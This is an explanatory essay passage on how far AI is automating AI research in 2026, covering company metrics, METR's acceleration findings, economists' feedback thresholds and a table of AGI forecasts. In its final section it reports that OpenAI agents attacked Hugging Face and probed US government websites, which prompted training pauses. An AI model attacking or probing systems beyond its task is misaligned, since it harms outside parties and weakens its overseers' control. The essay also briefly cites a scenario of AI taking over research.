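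Anthropic published the most direct measure in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company rates its research and development on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative, and none had reached AL5.

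Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and the lack of a standard method. The share of work Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. In the same month, about a fifth of American firms used AI in any way, so automation is much further along at this laboratory than in the wider economy.

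OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions.

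The amount of AI labour has grown faster than its independence. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were running for about three times as many. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People had to review all of this code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review had become the new bottleneck.

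The pace of progress is more relevant to feedback than the number of agents or lines of code. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card gives a speed-up of 1.5 times or more.

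METR's November study is more recent and relies less on Anthropic's own judgement. It found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of the gain to AI. As thezvi points out, part of the acceleration shows up only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which may explain why outsiders like Todd had seen less of it.

METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of those conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. He defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders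 in much the same position as in January 2026, when CSET's *When AI Builds AI* said that evidence on automated AI research depended on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides some evidence from outside AI companies. Its entrants have made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions by mid-2026. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

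### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed without starting an explosion, because companies are also adding chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI alone could keep progress accelerating if those inputs stopped growing. They estimate from existing data that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The feedback loop between better AI and research effort therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent.

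They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent a point if the gain is spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 per cent a point.

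They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Even the first half of that is uncertain, for two reasons:

- The 9 per cent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.
- The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At seven times a year, with research effort growing as before, it would fall to about 9 per cent. One recent estimate that the economists cite is ten times a year.

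Other errors could have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the economists assume, each unit of it yields less progress than they estimate, and the threshold is higher. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

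A loop that passed the threshold could also fall back below it. For example, if a company's software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the software's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will help with some parts of training a model much more than others.

### What the dated forecasts date

Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to the next century, and they refer to different events. The earliest is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

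Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, asks about AI that passes fixed sets of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels in 2026 about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about machines that do people's work better and more cheaply, a scenario very close to Chace's strict economic singularity.

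| What the forecast dates | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | AI Futures Project | 2027, in a scenario |
| | OpenAI | March 2028, as a target |
| | Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| AI passes particular tests | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| | Kurzweil, Turing test | 2029 |
| | Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI beats most professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
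| | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines can do all paid work better and more cheaply | Chace | the 2030s or about 2040 |
| | AI Impacts, asked about every task | 2047 |
| | AI Impacts, asked about every occupation | 2116 |
| AI goes far beyond human intelligence | AI Futures Project | end of 2027, in a scenario |
| | Kurzweil | 2045 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from the definitions. On Metaculus, the harder set of tests, which includes assembling a model car, adds about four years. Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers asked about "every task" gave a median date 69 years earlier than those asked about every occupation, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks and the two questions describe nearly the same outcome. The change in wording moved the median by far more than the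 seven years between Chace's 2040 and the survey's 2047.

Some forecasts also look earlier than they are because they are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for such AI, assuming that most of them would agree before 2100 that it existed. They gave that agreement an 80 per cent chance, so their unconditional forecast is roughly half of that, a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

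Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

Comparing dates from different forecasters can't show which singularity comes first, because the order may only reflect who expects faster progress. Only forecasters who date both events, or describe how one leads to the other, can help establish the order. Chace puts the loss of paid work a few years before superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes first, and robots take over most physical work afterwards. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, which is ample time for paid work to disappear first, as Chace expects, though Kurzweil does not predict an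 end to paid work.

### Pauses and the pace of development

All these dates depend partly on what companies and governments decide. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking dangers. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the total amount of training fell little. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites.

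Companies are reluctant to slow down alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). In June the company called for a verifiable way to slow or pause development globally, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. METR was then still collecting its evidence on Anthropic's own acceleration.

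Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Such choices could change the order of the two singularities as well as their dates. A long pause in training would delay superintelligence, but employers could keep adopting existing models, which would make Chace's order more likely. Laws that reserved jobs for people but did not restrict AI research would make the reverse order more likely, because machines could then surpass people while most adults still had jobs.
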